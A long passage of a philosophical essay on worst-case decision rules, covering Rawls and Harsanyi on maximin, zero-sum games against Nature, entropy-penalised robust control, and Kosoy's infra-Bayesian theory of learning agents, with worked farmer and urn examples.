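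Rawls also gave a weaker reply to a different set of counterexamples. In one of them, a doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia, an otherwise healthy person and someone dying of cancer. Harsanyi objected that the difference principle would give the drug to the cancer patient, although the healthier patient would benefit far more. Rawls answered in 1974 that maximin applied to large-scale questions about institutions, not to small ones like this. Harsanyi rightly replied that the number of people involved cannot determine which moral principles apply, and that the same conflict arises when a whole country allocates medical resources.

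Harsanyi also denied that anyone can do without probabilities. Suppose you can choose between \$100 if a candidate wins an election and \$100 if the candidate loses. Either bet is free, so you should take one, and Harsanyi infers from your choice whether you think the candidate's chances are at least one half or at most one half. But the chooser facing Ellsberg's second urn would also accept one of two opposite bets, although no single probability fits her preferences. Harsanyi's stronger argument relies on the axioms of expected utility, but a maxmin chooser rejects one of them, the independence axiom.

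An encyclopedia entry, *Maximin Principle*, lists three replies from Rawls's defenders. They argue that the stakes and finality of the choice make caution rational, that aversion to unknown probabilities is easier to defend than aversion to known risks, and that the original position is a game whose players look for an equilibrium. The first two replies elaborate on Rawls's conditions. The third assumes that the chooser faces opponents, but neither the traveller nor Gardiner's government does.

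### How much work is left for maximin

The reply to Harsanyi succeeds by restricting the rule to a special kind of case, in which an expected-utility maximiser may choose the same option anyway. We can test this by changing the example to meet Rawls's conditions. Suppose the only aircraft is an untested prototype with no safety record, the New York job is good, and the Chicago job is slightly better. Death is worth 0, the New York job 99 and the Chicago job 100.

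If $p$ is the chance of a crash, flying has an expected utility of $100(1-p)$, which exceeds 99 only if $p$ is below 1%. More generally, suppose the alternative to a guaranteed option brings an extra $g$ if all goes well and a loss of $L$ if it does not. Expected utility favours the alternative only if

$$p < \frac{g}{g+L}.$$

This threshold is close to zero when there is little to gain, which makes $g$ small, and the bad outcome is intolerable, which makes $L$ large. The traveller does not need an exact probability for the crash. If she is confident that it is above 1%, she should stay in New York under expected utility too. Her refusal to board therefore doesn't show that she thinks a crash is nearly certain. Harsanyi's charge applies to someone who would still refuse however much better the Chicago job became.

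Even Rawls's table of dollar amounts shows this kind of agreement. If the circumstances are equally likely, decision 3 has an expected payoff of about \$633, against about \$433 for each of the others. It has the highest expected payoff whenever the chance of circumstance 1 is above about 32%, however the remaining probability is divided. If losing \$700 would be intolerable and gains above \$500 hardly matter, decision 3 would have the highest expected utility even when circumstance 1 is much less likely than that.

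The rules can still lead to different choices when the threshold lies within the range of plausible probabilities. Suppose the traveller thinks the crash risk could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%. The worst expected utility of flying is 95, so a maxmin chooser stays, while an expected-utility maximiser whose best estimate is 0.5% flies. But staying lowers the traveller's expected utility by at most 1, even if the aircraft is perfectly safe. Minimax regret also favours staying, and so does the Hurwicz rule unless its weight on the best case is above 0.99.

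Rawls's conditions seem to give a good reason to take the guaranteed option, but not much reason to prefer maximin to its rivals. Harsanyi claimed something close to this. He accepted that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but only when the option it recommends has the highest expected utility available, or almost the highest. The rule can still be useful in those cases because it spares the chooser a difficult estimate that would probably not change her decision.

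Rawls's later account is close to this. He wrote that the parties in the original position don't have to use maximin, and that it is a device for making them consider what their fundamental interests are. He was willing to represent those interests by a utility function that is steep below the guaranteed minimum and nearly flat above it, although he denied that this made his theory utilitarian. He also relied less on the absence of probabilities, partly to avoid disputes about what probability means.

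That change fits the argument in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* that risk avoidance supports both the difference principle and the precautionary principle better than ambiguity aversion does. Rawls's parties would presumably refuse to risk belonging to a persecuted minority even if they knew exactly how large it would be. The paper also describes versions of these principles that give worst cases more attention than other outcomes but still consider the others.

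One disagreement remains that the calculation cannot settle. Rawls thought that no amount of wealth could compensate for risking some liberties, and no finite $L$ can represent this. But if nothing can compensate for a loss, the slightest chance of it outweighs every other consideration, and Harsanyi's objection applies again. Rawls could avoid the problem because he thought his principles offered an acceptable option without the risk. A government choosing between climate policies may have no such option, and then it has to compare how likely each policy is to end in disaster.

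### A hundred favourable bets

People decide thousands of times whether to cross a street. To see how repetition affects a worst-case rule, suppose someone offers the farmer a hundred bets on a fair coin. The farmer gains 2 units of utility for each heads and loses 1 for each tails, and these amounts add up over the series. Declining a bet is worth 0.

| | One bet | All hundred bets |
|---|---|---|
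| Worst state | −1 | −100 |
| Worst expectation, fair coin | 0.5 | 50 |
| Worst expectation, chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.2 | 20 |

If the farmer applies the worst-state rule to each bet, she declines them all. She also declines the series as a whole, because its worst state is a hundred tails in a row. The probability of that is less than one in $10^{30}$, and the chance of losing anything over the series is only about 1 in 2,300. Under maxmin expected utility, the credal set contains only one distribution when the odds are known, so she accepts every bet. She also accepts if she suspects that the coin is biased, as long as the lowest chance of heads in her set is above one third.

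With independent coin tosses, the farmer's decision depends only on whether she compares worst states or worst expectations. Whether she judges the bets singly or together matters when gains in some bets are guaranteed to offset losses in others. For example, she might bet on cards from a shuffled deck of fifty winning and fifty losing cards, where the dealer turns over every card whether she bets or not. The first card has even odds, so under the worst-state rule she still wouldn't bet on it. But if she commits in advance to betting on all hundred cards, she gains exactly 50 in every state. If she applies the worst-state rule card by card, she waits until all the losing cards are gone. On average about one winning card is left by then, so she can expect to gain about 2.

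The same can happen with credal sets. Suppose the chance of winning any particular bet could be as low as 0.3, but the farmer knows that the chances average at least 0.45 over the hundred bets. A single bet has a worst expected utility of −0.1, so she declines every bet if she considers each one separately. The whole series has a worst expected utility of 35, because the chances cannot all be as low as 0.3.

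This suggests a better defence of Rawls's restriction to large-scale questions than the one Harsanyi attacked. A choice of basic institutions can cover a whole life, in which some losses are offset, while a choice about one flight is a small part of a larger plan. Looking at the whole plan can also justify more caution, because some losses are permanent. A 1% chance of ruin may seem tolerable once, but taking that risk a hundred independent times gives a 63% chance of ruin.

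Harsanyi's example also changes when the traveller is choosing a plan for a whole life. He had to assume that the traveller could die soon only in a plane crash, but someone who never flies can still die young. The worst states of the two plans are therefore equally bad, and the worst-state rule no longer favours staying at home. If the traveller compares worst expectations instead, decades in a better job can outweigh a tiny increase in the risk of death.

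## The case from a game against an imagined adversary

A chooser who faces no real opponent can still treat her decision as a game by imagining an opponent who wants the worst to happen. The mathematics of games then helps her find a worst-case plan and prove that no other plan guarantees a better outcome. It is less clear whether the mathematics also gives her a reason to adopt that plan.

### Turning a decision into a game

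In a two-person zero-sum game, each player chooses without knowing the other's choice, and one player's gain is the other's loss. Wald interpreted the statistical decision problem as such a game. The experimenter chooses a decision function, Nature chooses the true distribution from the class $\Omega$, and the experimenter's risk is Nature's gain. In terms of rewards, the agent picks a policy $\pi$, Nature picks a distribution $P$ from a credal set $C$, and the agent receives $V(\pi,P)$. Since a policy is a complete plan, even a problem with many steps becomes a game in which each side moves once.

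Sniedovich gives a small table that shows why the order of moves matters:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Option 2 | 4 | 1 |

If the agent moves first and Nature replies, the agent should take option 1, which guarantees 2. If Nature has to move first, it does best with state 2, and the agent replies with option 1 and gets 3. The second mover can always ignore what the first one did, so moving second never hurts. In every such game, therefore,

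$$\max_\pi \min_P V(\pi,P) \;\le\; \min_P \max_\pi V(\pi,P).$$

Randomising closes the gap. An agent who takes option 1 with probability 3/4 has an expected payoff of 2.5 in either state. If Nature makes the two states equally likely, both options have an expected payoff of 2.5, so the agent cannot expect more than that. A strategy that randomises like this is called mixed, and one that doesn't is called pure.

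The minimax theorem states that with mixed strategies the two sides of the inequality are always equal in a finite game. There is then a saddle point, a pair $(\pi^*,P^*)$ such that

$$V(\pi,P^*) \;\le\; V(\pi^*,P^*) \;\le\; V(\pi^*,P) \quad \text{for every } \pi \text{ and } P.$$

The first inequality means that the agent has no better reply to $P^*$ than $\pi^*$. The second means that Nature cannot lower the payoff any further while the agent plays $\pi^*$. Von Neumann proved the theorem for finite games. Wald extended it to infinite games under additional conditions, because an experimenter usually has infinitely many decision functions and Nature infinitely many distributions.

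The farmer with the 1-in-5 forecast has already found her half of a saddle point, the lottery that sows maize with probability 10/11 and rice with probability 1/11. Nature's half is a distribution that gives dry, normal and wet seasons probabilities of about 0.20, 0.35 and 0.45. Against that distribution, maize and rice are each worth about 4.55 and millet is worth 3, so the farmer can't guarantee more than the 4.55 her lottery gives her.

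### What the theorem requires

Both players must be able to mix, or the two sides of the inequality can differ. Ellsberg's second urn, which holds red and black balls in unknown proportions, is an example. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, betting on either colour guarantees only 0, because the urn might contain no balls of that colour. But if Nature has to move first, it can hold the agent to 1/2 by filling the urn half and half. The two sides are therefore 0 and 1/2. Letting a fair coin choose the colour raises the agent's guarantee to 1/2 as well.

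Now suppose the urn is either all red or all black. The coin toss still guarantees 1/2. But if Nature has to choose one of these two urns openly, the agent bets on the right colour and wins for certain. The credal set has to be convex so that Nature can also choose mixtures. The closed, convex set generated by the two urns includes a fifty-fifty distribution, which limits the agent to 1/2 again. Convexity therefore doesn't change what any policy guarantees, but without it there may be no single distribution under which no policy can beat the best guarantee.

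In a sequential problem, the agent could randomise once at the start among complete plans, or randomise individual decisions along the way. Wald showed that the two methods are equivalent for his experimenter. He therefore treated each randomised decision function as a single strategy and did not need to mix them further.

### Nature and the bookie

Wald recognised that the analogy is imperfect, because the experimenter wants to minimise the risk but we can hardly say that Nature wants to maximise it. He still thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" for the experimenter to behave as if Nature did, since the experimenter does not know Nature's choice. The game also led to his proof that, under very general conditions, if a decision function is neither a best response to some prior nor a limit of such responses, some other decision function has a risk that is never higher and is sometimes lower.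 A statistician who rejects minimax can still use this result to discard bad procedures.

In *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2011) replace Nature with a bookie, who picks a probability distribution from a given set. Chance then draws a signal, which both players see, and the agent acts. Chance then draws the outcome, and the agent pays her loss to the bookie. They prove that this game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone, and that in any equilibrium the agent uses a minimax decision rule. They write that one can view this result as a justification of minimax.

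That seems right for someone who really is playing against a bookie, but how it applies to the farmer is much less clear. Against Nature's half of the saddle point, her lottery, sowing only maize and sowing only rice are each worth 4.55, so being a best response doesn't single out the lottery. She needs the lottery because, if she sowed only maize, a hostile player would shift probability from normal seasons to wet ones until her expected utility fell to 4.2. A bookie would do this, but the weather doesn't respond to what she sows.

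Grünwald and Halpern accept that agents rarely face a bookie who tries to make them suffer. In their view, agents who know only that the distribution belongs to some set first decide to prepare for the worst, and the game then makes that decision precise by helping to distinguish different ways of preparing. For example, the agent may need a different plan if the bookie can wait for the signal before choosing a distribution.

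They also think that minimax is less pessimistic than its reputation suggests, and cite the Monty Hall problem. A prize is behind one of three doors with equal probability. The contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with no prize behind it and offers a switch. If the contestant's first pick was right, the host has two doors he could open, and she doesn't know how he chooses between them. But a contestant who always switches wins exactly when her first pick was wrong, so she wins with probability 2/3 however the host chooses. Minimax therefore recommends switching, as the usual solution does, but without assuming that the host chooses at random. An adversary can do little harm if the unknown part of the problem hardly affects the best policy.

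### An adversary who pays for distortions

In the games so far, Nature may use any distribution in the set without penalty and none outside it. Economists often use a softer limit in robust control, the search for policies that still perform well if the model behind them is somewhat wrong. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) starts with a decision maker who has one fully specified model but regards it as only an approximation. A "malevolent" second agent may replace the model with another one, but incurs a penalty that grows with the size of the change.

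The charge depends on relative entropy, which measures how far a distribution $P$ departs from a reference distribution $Q$:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_s P(s)\log\frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}.$$

It is zero if the two are the same and positive otherwise. For a single decision, the agent solves

$$\max_a \min_P \Big\{\mathbb{E}_P[u(a,s)] + \theta\, D(P\,\|\,Q)\Big\},$$

where $\theta > 0$ is the price of a unit of relative entropy. The adversary wants the total to be low, so it departs from $Q$ only where the harm to the agent exceeds the charge. The dynamic version has the same form, with discounted utility and discounted relative entropy in place of the two terms.

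Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, give the solution of the inner problem. The adversary multiplies the reference probability of each state by $e^{-u(a,s)/\theta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1, which shifts probability towards the states where the act does badly. The act's score is then

$$-\theta \log \sum_s Q(s)\,e^{-u(a,s)/\theta}.$$

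Suppose the farmer's reference model makes the three seasons equally likely, and that she must sow a single crop. Her scores are:

| | No distortion ($\theta = \infty$) | $\theta = 5$ | $\theta = 2$ | Limit as $\theta \to 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millet | 3 | **3** | **3** | **3** |
| Maize | **4** | **3.51** | 2.80 | 1 |
| Rice | 3.33 | 1.70 | 0.80 | 0 |

When the penalty parameter $\theta$ is infinite, the farmer trusts her model and maximises expected utility. At $\theta = 5$, maize still has the highest score, 3.51 against millet's 3. The adversary's reply to maize raises the chance of a dry season from 1/3 to about 55%. This lowers maize's expected utility to about 3.0, and the penalty adds back about 0.5. The farmer switches to millet once $\theta$ falls below about 2.45, and her rule approaches the worst-state rule as $\theta$ approaches zero.

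Instead of penalizing the adversary for departing from $Q$, one can set a limit $\eta$ and let it use any $P$ with $D(P\,\|\,Q) \le \eta$. These distributions form a credal set, so the agent is using maxmin expected utility. Hansen and colleagues show that the two versions are closely linked, with $\theta$ acting as the penalty that makes the adversary go exactly to the limit. For maize, $\theta = 5$ corresponds to $\eta \approx 0.10$. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem left open where a credal set comes from. One practical way to build one is to take the best model available and include every distribution within a certain distance of it.

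The distance still has to be justified. *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* (Hansen and Sargent, 2010) limits it using detection error probabilities, which measure how often a statistical test would confuse the adversary's model with the reference model. Kasa similarly limits an imagined "evil agent" to models that could plausibly have generated the observed data. This rules out absurd disasters, but it also restricts the adversary to possibilities that the reference model already allows. If $Q$ gives a state zero probability, the penalty for giving it any positive probability is infinite. In the continuous-time models of Hansen and colleagues, the adversary can change the drift of a process but not its volatility. A policy that is robust in this sense may still be badly exposed to an event that its designer left out.

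What the adversary may distort also matters. The score above depends only on the reference probabilities, so the farmer would be cautious even if she knew they were exactly right. Hansen and colleagues point out that an agent with no adversary but more aversion to risk can make the same choices. Hansen and Miao therefore also consider an adversary who can change only the agent's prior over models, not the probabilities within each model. This adversary has nothing to change if the agent is certain of one model, so this version is closer to ambiguity aversion, which disappears once the agent knows the odds.

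### When the adversary moves

The agent with the unknown urn guaranteed 1/2 by tossing a coin. This assumes that Nature fills the urn before the toss. If Nature fills the urn after seeing how the coin lands, it can always choose the other colour, and the guarantee falls to 0.

Nature can know the agent's strategy without hurting her chances. If it knows that she will toss a fair coin, but not how the coin will land, she still wins half the time. The minimax theorem implies that the order of moves doesn't matter as long as the players reveal only their probabilities. The agent loses the benefit of randomising when Nature can respond to the result. If there is a chance $\varepsilon$ that Nature sees the toss in time to respond, the coin guarantees her a winning probability of $(1-\varepsilon)/2$.

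Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom of uncertainty aversion relies on the same assumption. If the urn's contents could depend on the toss, the mixture would be no better than the bets it mixes, and the chooser would have no reason to prefer it. Such dependence is far-fetched for an urn that someone filled yesterday, but less so when the chooser is a computer program whose random numbers another program can predict.

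Researchers in infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses only partly describe the world, call the adversary Murphy, after Murphy's law. They usually give the agent only deterministic policies. To randomise, the agent must choose an action that consults a random device, and the device's output is part of the next observation. Murphy has as much influence over the device as the agent's hypothesis allows.

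In the urn example, the agent plans to consult the coin and bet on the colour it indicates. If every distribution in the credal set makes the coin fair and independent of the ball, this plan guarantees 1/2. If the set leaves the relation between coin and ball open, the plan guarantees 0, even if the coin is certain to land heads half the time in the long run. The usual treatment of mixed strategies tacitly assumes that the agent has a private source of randomness. In the infra-Bayesian treatment, she must state what she assumes about that source, and nothing is lost because she can still assume a secure coin.

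### What the game provides

Treating the problem as a game helps to find and check solutions. Wald's method is to guess a prior, work out the best response to it, and compare that response's average risk under the prior with its maximum risk. If the two risks are equal, the response is a minimax solution. The farmer can check her lottery in the same way, without examining the other plans one by one.

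The adversary also helps to find a rule's weak points. Hansen and colleagues say its role is to make the decision maker explore how fragile a rule is when the data depart from the model. The farmer's lottery does equally well in normal and wet seasons, so an adversary can hurt her only by making a dry season more likely. If she can pay for one more forecast before drawing lots, she might first look for one that helps predict a dry season.

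Planning against an adversary also guarantees a minimum level of performance. *Dynamic Games with Nature* (Xepapadeas, 2015) applies robust control to international pollution, with Nature as a "fictitious adversarial agent" playing against a regulator. Nature's role is to determine a lower bound on how well the regulator's policy performs. With an entropy penalty, the bound falls gradually as the distribution $P$ moves away from the model $Q$. If the farmer's score for maize is 3.51 at $\theta = 5$, the expected utility of maize under any $P$ is at least $3.51 - 5\,D(P\,\|\,Q)$, so a small error in her model can bring it only slightly below 3.51.

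This is also the usual reply to the old objection that Nature is indifferent and does not pick the worst state out of spite. The reply is correct, because minimising over a set is just a way to calculate a bound, and the bound holds whatever Nature is like. But a sceptic who agrees that the farmer's lottery guarantees 4.55 is still likely to ask why the farmer should choose the plan with the highest guarantee. If dry, normal and wet seasons in fact have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the lottery is worth 5 on average, while rice is worth 7.

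In a real zero-sum game, the agent has two reasons to play the minimax strategy. It guarantees the best worst-case payoff, and it is a best reply to a competent opponent, who will play its own minimax strategy. The second reason doesn't apply when the opponent is imaginary, so the agent needs some other reason to value the guarantee, such as Rawls's concern to avoid intolerable outcomes or a preference for hedging.

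The guarantee covers only the probabilities in the set. If the forecast is wrong and the chance of a dry season is one half, the farmer's lottery is worth about 3.2, below the 4.55 that seemed guaranteed. A larger set would have protected her better, but she would have had to include a possibility she thought she had ruled out.

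## The case from incomplete models of the world

The farmer's guarantee failed because the true chance of a dry season lay outside her credal set. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher who studies the mathematics of learning agents, thinks every learner in a complicated world faces a version of this problem. She and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to deal with it, and *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents the theory as a repair to Bayesian learning. Their argument for a worst-case rule starts from the kinds of hypotheses a limited learner can hold.

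### A learner smaller than its world

A Bayesian learner has a list of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability to every possible sequence of observations, and a prior that assigns a weight to each hypothesis. If the true distribution is on the list with positive weight, the problem is called realizable. A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then guarantees that the learner's predictions will eventually match the truth, at least for the policy she is following. If the truth is not on the list, she has no such guarantee.

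*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates this with coin flips. A learner assumes that a coin has a fixed bias and that all biases are equally likely. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, she gives heads a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$ on the next flip. If heads and tails in fact alternate, her estimate settles at 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best her hypotheses allow. If the coin instead lands heads once, then tails twice, then heads four times, then tails eight times, and so on, her estimate never settles. After 31 flips she has seen 21 heads and gives heads a probability of 2/3, just as a run of 32 tails begins. Her estimate takes 11 tails to fall to 1/2. In the next run it takes 21 heads to rise back to 1/2, and it keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3 however much data she collects.

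The learner could add a hypothesis about doubling runs, but Kosoy argues that no list of hypotheses will be long enough. A learner has to compute with her hypotheses, so each must be simpler to compute than she is. But the world contains the learner herself, and perhaps others who are trying to predict her. In an interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy said that Bayesian agents therefore have a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". They assign this false belief a probability of one.

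This argument has exceptions. One commenter on the coin-flip article pointed out that a learner can sometimes identify a process she cannot simulate. Suppose a black box takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group in which every point is linked to every other, or the size of the largest group with no links at all. Both are infeasible to compute for large networks, but she can tell them apart by submitting a network of 50 points that are all linked, for which the answer is 50 in the first case and 1 in the second. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that nobody can expect to write down a learnable class of hypotheses that includes an exact description of the universe. A model of the world inside the world also need not lead to an infinite regress, since a program can contain a compressed description of itself. So the strict impossibility claim looks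 shaky, but the practical claim seems right, since the farmer has no exact hypothesis about the weather and is not going to find one.

### Omega's two questions

The same article tries to show that this can cost a Bayesian money. Bob is a Bayesian, and Omega is an excellent predictor. Omega has two yes-no questions, and Bob thinks each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, independently of the other. Omega asks him one of them. He can bet on yes, bet on no or decline. A correct bet wins \$1.10 and a wrong one loses \$1.

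Bob has a single probability distribution over the two answers and Omega's choice of question. Whatever that distribution is, once he hears the question, either yes or no is at least 50% likely. One of the bets therefore has an expected gain of at least five cents, and he takes it. But Omega can predict the answers and also how Bob would bet on each question. Bob would be right about both only a quarter of the time. Otherwise Omega asks a question he will get wrong, so his expected result is

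$$\tfrac14 \times 1.10 - \tfrac34 \times 1 = -0.475.$$

The article calls this a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. Bob wins one round in four, though, so his loss becomes practically certain only over many rounds.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, also thinks the answers have even odds, but her credal set puts no constraint on how Omega chooses the question. If she plans to bet on both questions, her worst expected result is the same −0.475. If she plans to bet on only one, it is −0.50, because Omega can ask that question exactly when she would be wrong. Declining is worth 0 under every distribution in the set, so she declines.

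Bob could also avoid losing if he believed that Omega's choice depended on how he would bet. This is roughly how Omega works, and a Bayesian who has lost 30 of his first 40 bets has good reason to consider it, although the article treats it as an odd causal structure to believe in. The example is more convincing as an illustration that Bob needs to know more than Ingrid. He needs a suitable hypothesis about a predictor that understands him better than he understands it, while she can leave Omega's method unspecified.

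The example also depends on Omega predicting every bet. As with the unknown urn, a coin toss that Omega could not foresee would protect Ingrid. Her worst expected result would then be a gain of five cents, so she would bet under maximin. Her caution is also a disadvantage if an ordinary host picks the question at random. Bob then gains five cents a round on average, while Ingrid gains nothing unless she can learn what sort of host she is dealing with.

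### Hypotheses with blanks

To learn this, Ingrid needs more than one hypothesis. In infra-Bayesianism, each hypothesis is a partial model, which fixes some features of the world and uses a credal set to cover the possibilities for the rest. Kosoy's example is an endless sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0. The odd-numbered bits may follow no pattern that a computer could reproduce. The partial model is the set of all distributions that make the even bits 0 with certainty, whatever probabilities they give the odd ones.

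Filan asked why a Bayesian could not average over the distributions in this set. Kosoy answered that the average is itself a single distribution, so it makes definite predictions about the odd bits. The learner would again be assuming that the whole sequence is simple.

But a Bayesian does not always fail here. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, David Matolcsi, a mathematician who spent several months studying the theory under Kosoy, cites a 2011 result by Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about a learner whose prior covers all computable sequences. Its predictions for the even bits approach certainty whatever the odd bits do. If the even bits are 0 only with some fixed probability below 1, nobody knows whether the learner discovers this. No computer could run its prior anyway. Matolcsi complains that it should not take a difficult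 theorem to show that a learner can notice something so obvious.

An infra-Bayesian agent gives each partial model a weight, as a Bayesian does with ordinary hypotheses, and takes the worst case separately within each. If model $i$ has weight $w_i$ and allows the set of distributions $C_i(\pi)$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$, the agent chooses

$$\max_\pi \sum_i w_i \min_{P\in C_i(\pi)} \mathbb{E}_P[U].$$

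Suppose the farmer gives a weight of 0.9 to the forecast that the chance of a dry season is at most 1 in 5, and 0.1 to a model that allows any weather at all. Maize has a worst-case expected utility of 4.2 under the first model and 1 under the second, so its score is $0.9\times4.2+0.1\times1=3.88$. Millet scores 3, so she sows maize. She would switch to millet if her weight on the forecast fell below 0.625. Combining the two models into a single credal set, in which the chance of a dry season is at most 0.28, gives the same scores.

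Kosoy uses this to answer the charge that her agents would be paralysed by fear, always planning for a stroke in the next few seconds. In her theory, some partial model puts an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this model holds and plan accordingly. She says the theory assumes the worst only about what is "not only unknown but unknowable". She compares it to reasoning from axioms, where one can rely only on what is true in every world that satisfies them.

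"Unknowable" has to mean unknowable to this agent. If no model in its prior describes a regularity, the agent may keep assuming the worst about it, even if a better-equipped learner could easily have spotted it. Still, Kosoy's agent needs a weaker assumption than a Bayesian with limited computing power, who has to assume that the whole universe is simple and easy to compute. Kosoy's agent has to assume this only about some of the universe's properties.

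### What the agent can secure

Kosoy proved an early version of this claim for forecasting problems, in which the agent's actions affect its rewards but not its observations. Suppose the prior gives some partial model $C$ a positive weight, and the agent follows a policy $\pi^*$ that is optimal for the whole prior under the maximin rule. After a record $h_n$ of $n$ observations, let $G(h_n)$ be the highest expected utility that the agent could guarantee under $C$ by changing its policy from that point on. If the true distribution $P$ belongs to $C$, then with probability one

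$$\frac{\max\{\,G(h_n)-\mathbb{E}_P[U(\pi^*)],\;0\,\}}{P(h_n)\,\sum_{m>n}\gamma^m}\;\longrightarrow\;0.$$

The numerator is the amount by which the agent falls short of what $C$ would let it guarantee. This shortfall would shrink anyway, because a change of policy after $h_n$ matters only if $h_n$ occurs and affects only the rewards still to come. The denominator corrects for both effects, so the theorem implies that the agent eventually does at least as well as $C$ guarantees, even relative to what is still at stake.

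The proof first uses the minimax theorem to replace all the other models in the prior with one distribution, $\nu$, without changing which policy is optimal. If $\nu$'s predictions converge to the true ones, the agent loses nothing by taking $\nu$ into account. Otherwise, with probability one, the observations become vastly less probable under $\nu$ than under the truth, and $\nu$ stops influencing the agent's choices.

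The agent never has to find the true distribution, and the result holds for every partial model in the prior that the truth satisfies. This is an advantage over Bayesian learning, as another of Matolcsi's examples helps to show. Suppose the agent must guess a sequence that has a 1 at every position divisible by a square larger than 1 (such as 4, 8, 9 and 12) and a 0 everywhere else. A learner can do very well on every sequence that a finite-state machine could produce and still get every bit of this one wrong. No such machine is likely to match the sequence for long, so the learner's hypotheses give it almost no reason to prepare for the sequence.

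Suppose the prior includes the partial model "every fourth bit is 1", and the agent has no private coin. Always guessing 1 on the fourth bits guarantees that a quarter of its guesses are right, so in the long run it must do at least that well. But it can do so without getting the fourth bits right, for example by always guessing 0, which is right about 61% of the time. Matolcsi found this result only moderately satisfying. Kosoy replied that what matters is how well the agent does overall, and that a wrong guess on one bit might make other bits easier to guess.

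The theorem applies to an agent that already uses maximin, so it doesn't show that the agent should use it. Kosoy has also constructed ordinary probability forecasts that converge to any partial model on a countable list, provided that the truth satisfies it. That result doesn't involve utilities or worst cases. One could accept everything so far about incomplete models and still want a different rule for acting on them.

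Kosoy originally suggested minimax regret. When she presented the forecasting theorem, she said she had switched to minimax because the mathematics was considerably simpler, and that she hoped to prove similar results for minimax regret later. Simpler mathematics is a good reason for a mathematician to start with minimax, but it doesn't give an agent a reason to choose actions that way.

### Rewriting the Hurwicz rule as maximin

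She later gave two more arguments for maximin. In the first, she applies the Hurwicz rule to a credal set $C$, so the score $H_\lambda(a)$ now averages an act's lowest and highest expected utilities over the set, with weight $\lambda$ on the highest.

(In the comment that gives this argument, Kosoy's parameter $t$ is the weight on the worst case. In her comment on learnability, discussed below, it is the weight on the best.)

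Let $a^*$ be the act that the Hurwicz rule selects, and let $P^*$ be the distribution in $C$ under which $a^*$ does best. Mix every distribution in $C$ with $P^*$, giving $P^*$ a weight of $\lambda$, and call the new set $C_\lambda$. For any act $a$,

$$\min_{P\in C_\lambda}\mathbb{E}_P[u(a)]=(1-\lambda)\min_{P\in C}\mathbb{E}_P[u(a)]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{P^*}[u(a)]\;\le\;H_\lambda(a)\;\le\;H_\lambda(a^*).$$

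Both inequalities hold with equality for $a^*$. So $a^*$ has the highest worst-case score over $C_\lambda$, and an agent using maximin with this smaller set would choose it too.

With no forecast and $\lambda=1/2$, for example, the farmer sows rice, which does best in a wet season. The new set then contains every distribution in which the chance of a wet season is at least one half. Over this set, the worst expected utility is 5 for rice and 3 for both maize and millet. Maximin therefore also selects rice, with her optimism now represented as a belief that a wet season has at least an even chance.

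Kosoy concludes that agents using the Hurwicz rule are, to a first approximation, special cases of agents using maximin. She adds that if a Hurwicz agent's prior favours simple hypotheses, the new prior it needs as a maximin agent does too, as long as the utility function is simple and the weight on the worst case is not too small. If the utility function is complicated, the new prior can be badly biased.

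A commenter objected that this does not make maximin fundamental. He thought the argument instead suggested that priors favouring simple hypotheses look like Hurwicz rules, or even justify them. Kosoy replied that she was only trying to show that someone who already accepts the Hurwicz rule can express it in terms of maximin, not to justify the rule itself.

The objection seems right, because the new set depends on the payoffs. If the farmer could also sow a desert crop that yields 11 in a dry season and 0 otherwise, the Hurwicz rule would select it, and the new set would give a dry season a chance of at least one half. Her information about the weather hasn't changed, so it is hard to regard $C_\lambda$ as a description of what she knows. A similar argument works against maximin, because if an agent can randomise, its maximin policy is a best response to the least favourable prior, and one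 could just as well call maximin a special case of expected utility. The reduction shows that maximin can reproduce an optimist's choice, which is useful when proving theorems about both rules.

### Learnability as a test

Kosoy's second argument is more original. She asks which decision rules an agent could learn to follow well if it started without knowing which partial model was true. As far as she knows, nobody has used learnability as a criterion in axiomatic decision theory.

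Let $D$ be a decision rule's score for a set of distributions over short stretches of experience, where the discount factor $\gamma$ determines how much weight later stretches receive. For maximin, $D$ is the lowest expected reward over the set. A class of partial models is learnable under the rule if there are policies $\pi_\gamma$ such that, for every model $\Lambda$ in the class,

$$\lim_{\gamma\to1}\Big(\max_\pi D_\gamma(\Lambda(\pi))-D_\gamma(\Lambda(\pi_\gamma))\Big)=0.$$

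Here $\Lambda(\pi)$ is the set of distributions that the model allows under $\pi$. The quantity in brackets is the agent's learning regret, its shortfall from what it could have secured if it had known the right model. This shortfall must go to zero as the agent becomes more patient.

Some classes fail this test whatever rule the agent uses. Suppose that in one world, going left first leads to permanent bliss and going right first leads to permanent misery, and that in another world the effects are reversed. No policy can do well in both. Kosoy therefore considers classes in which the agent can recover from mistakes, for instance because it can get from any state to any other.

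Maximin passes for natural classes of this kind. Matolcsi proves this for a row of slot machines, where each partial model limits each machine's payout probabilities but Nature can vary them within those limits. The agent usually plays the machine with the best average so far and tries the others less and less often. If the true model guarantees an average of at least 5 from some machine, the agent will eventually see an average of about 5 or more from that machine. It will stay with another machine only if that machine's average is at least as high. Nature can therefore mislead the agent about which machine is best only by paying it at least the guaranteed amount.

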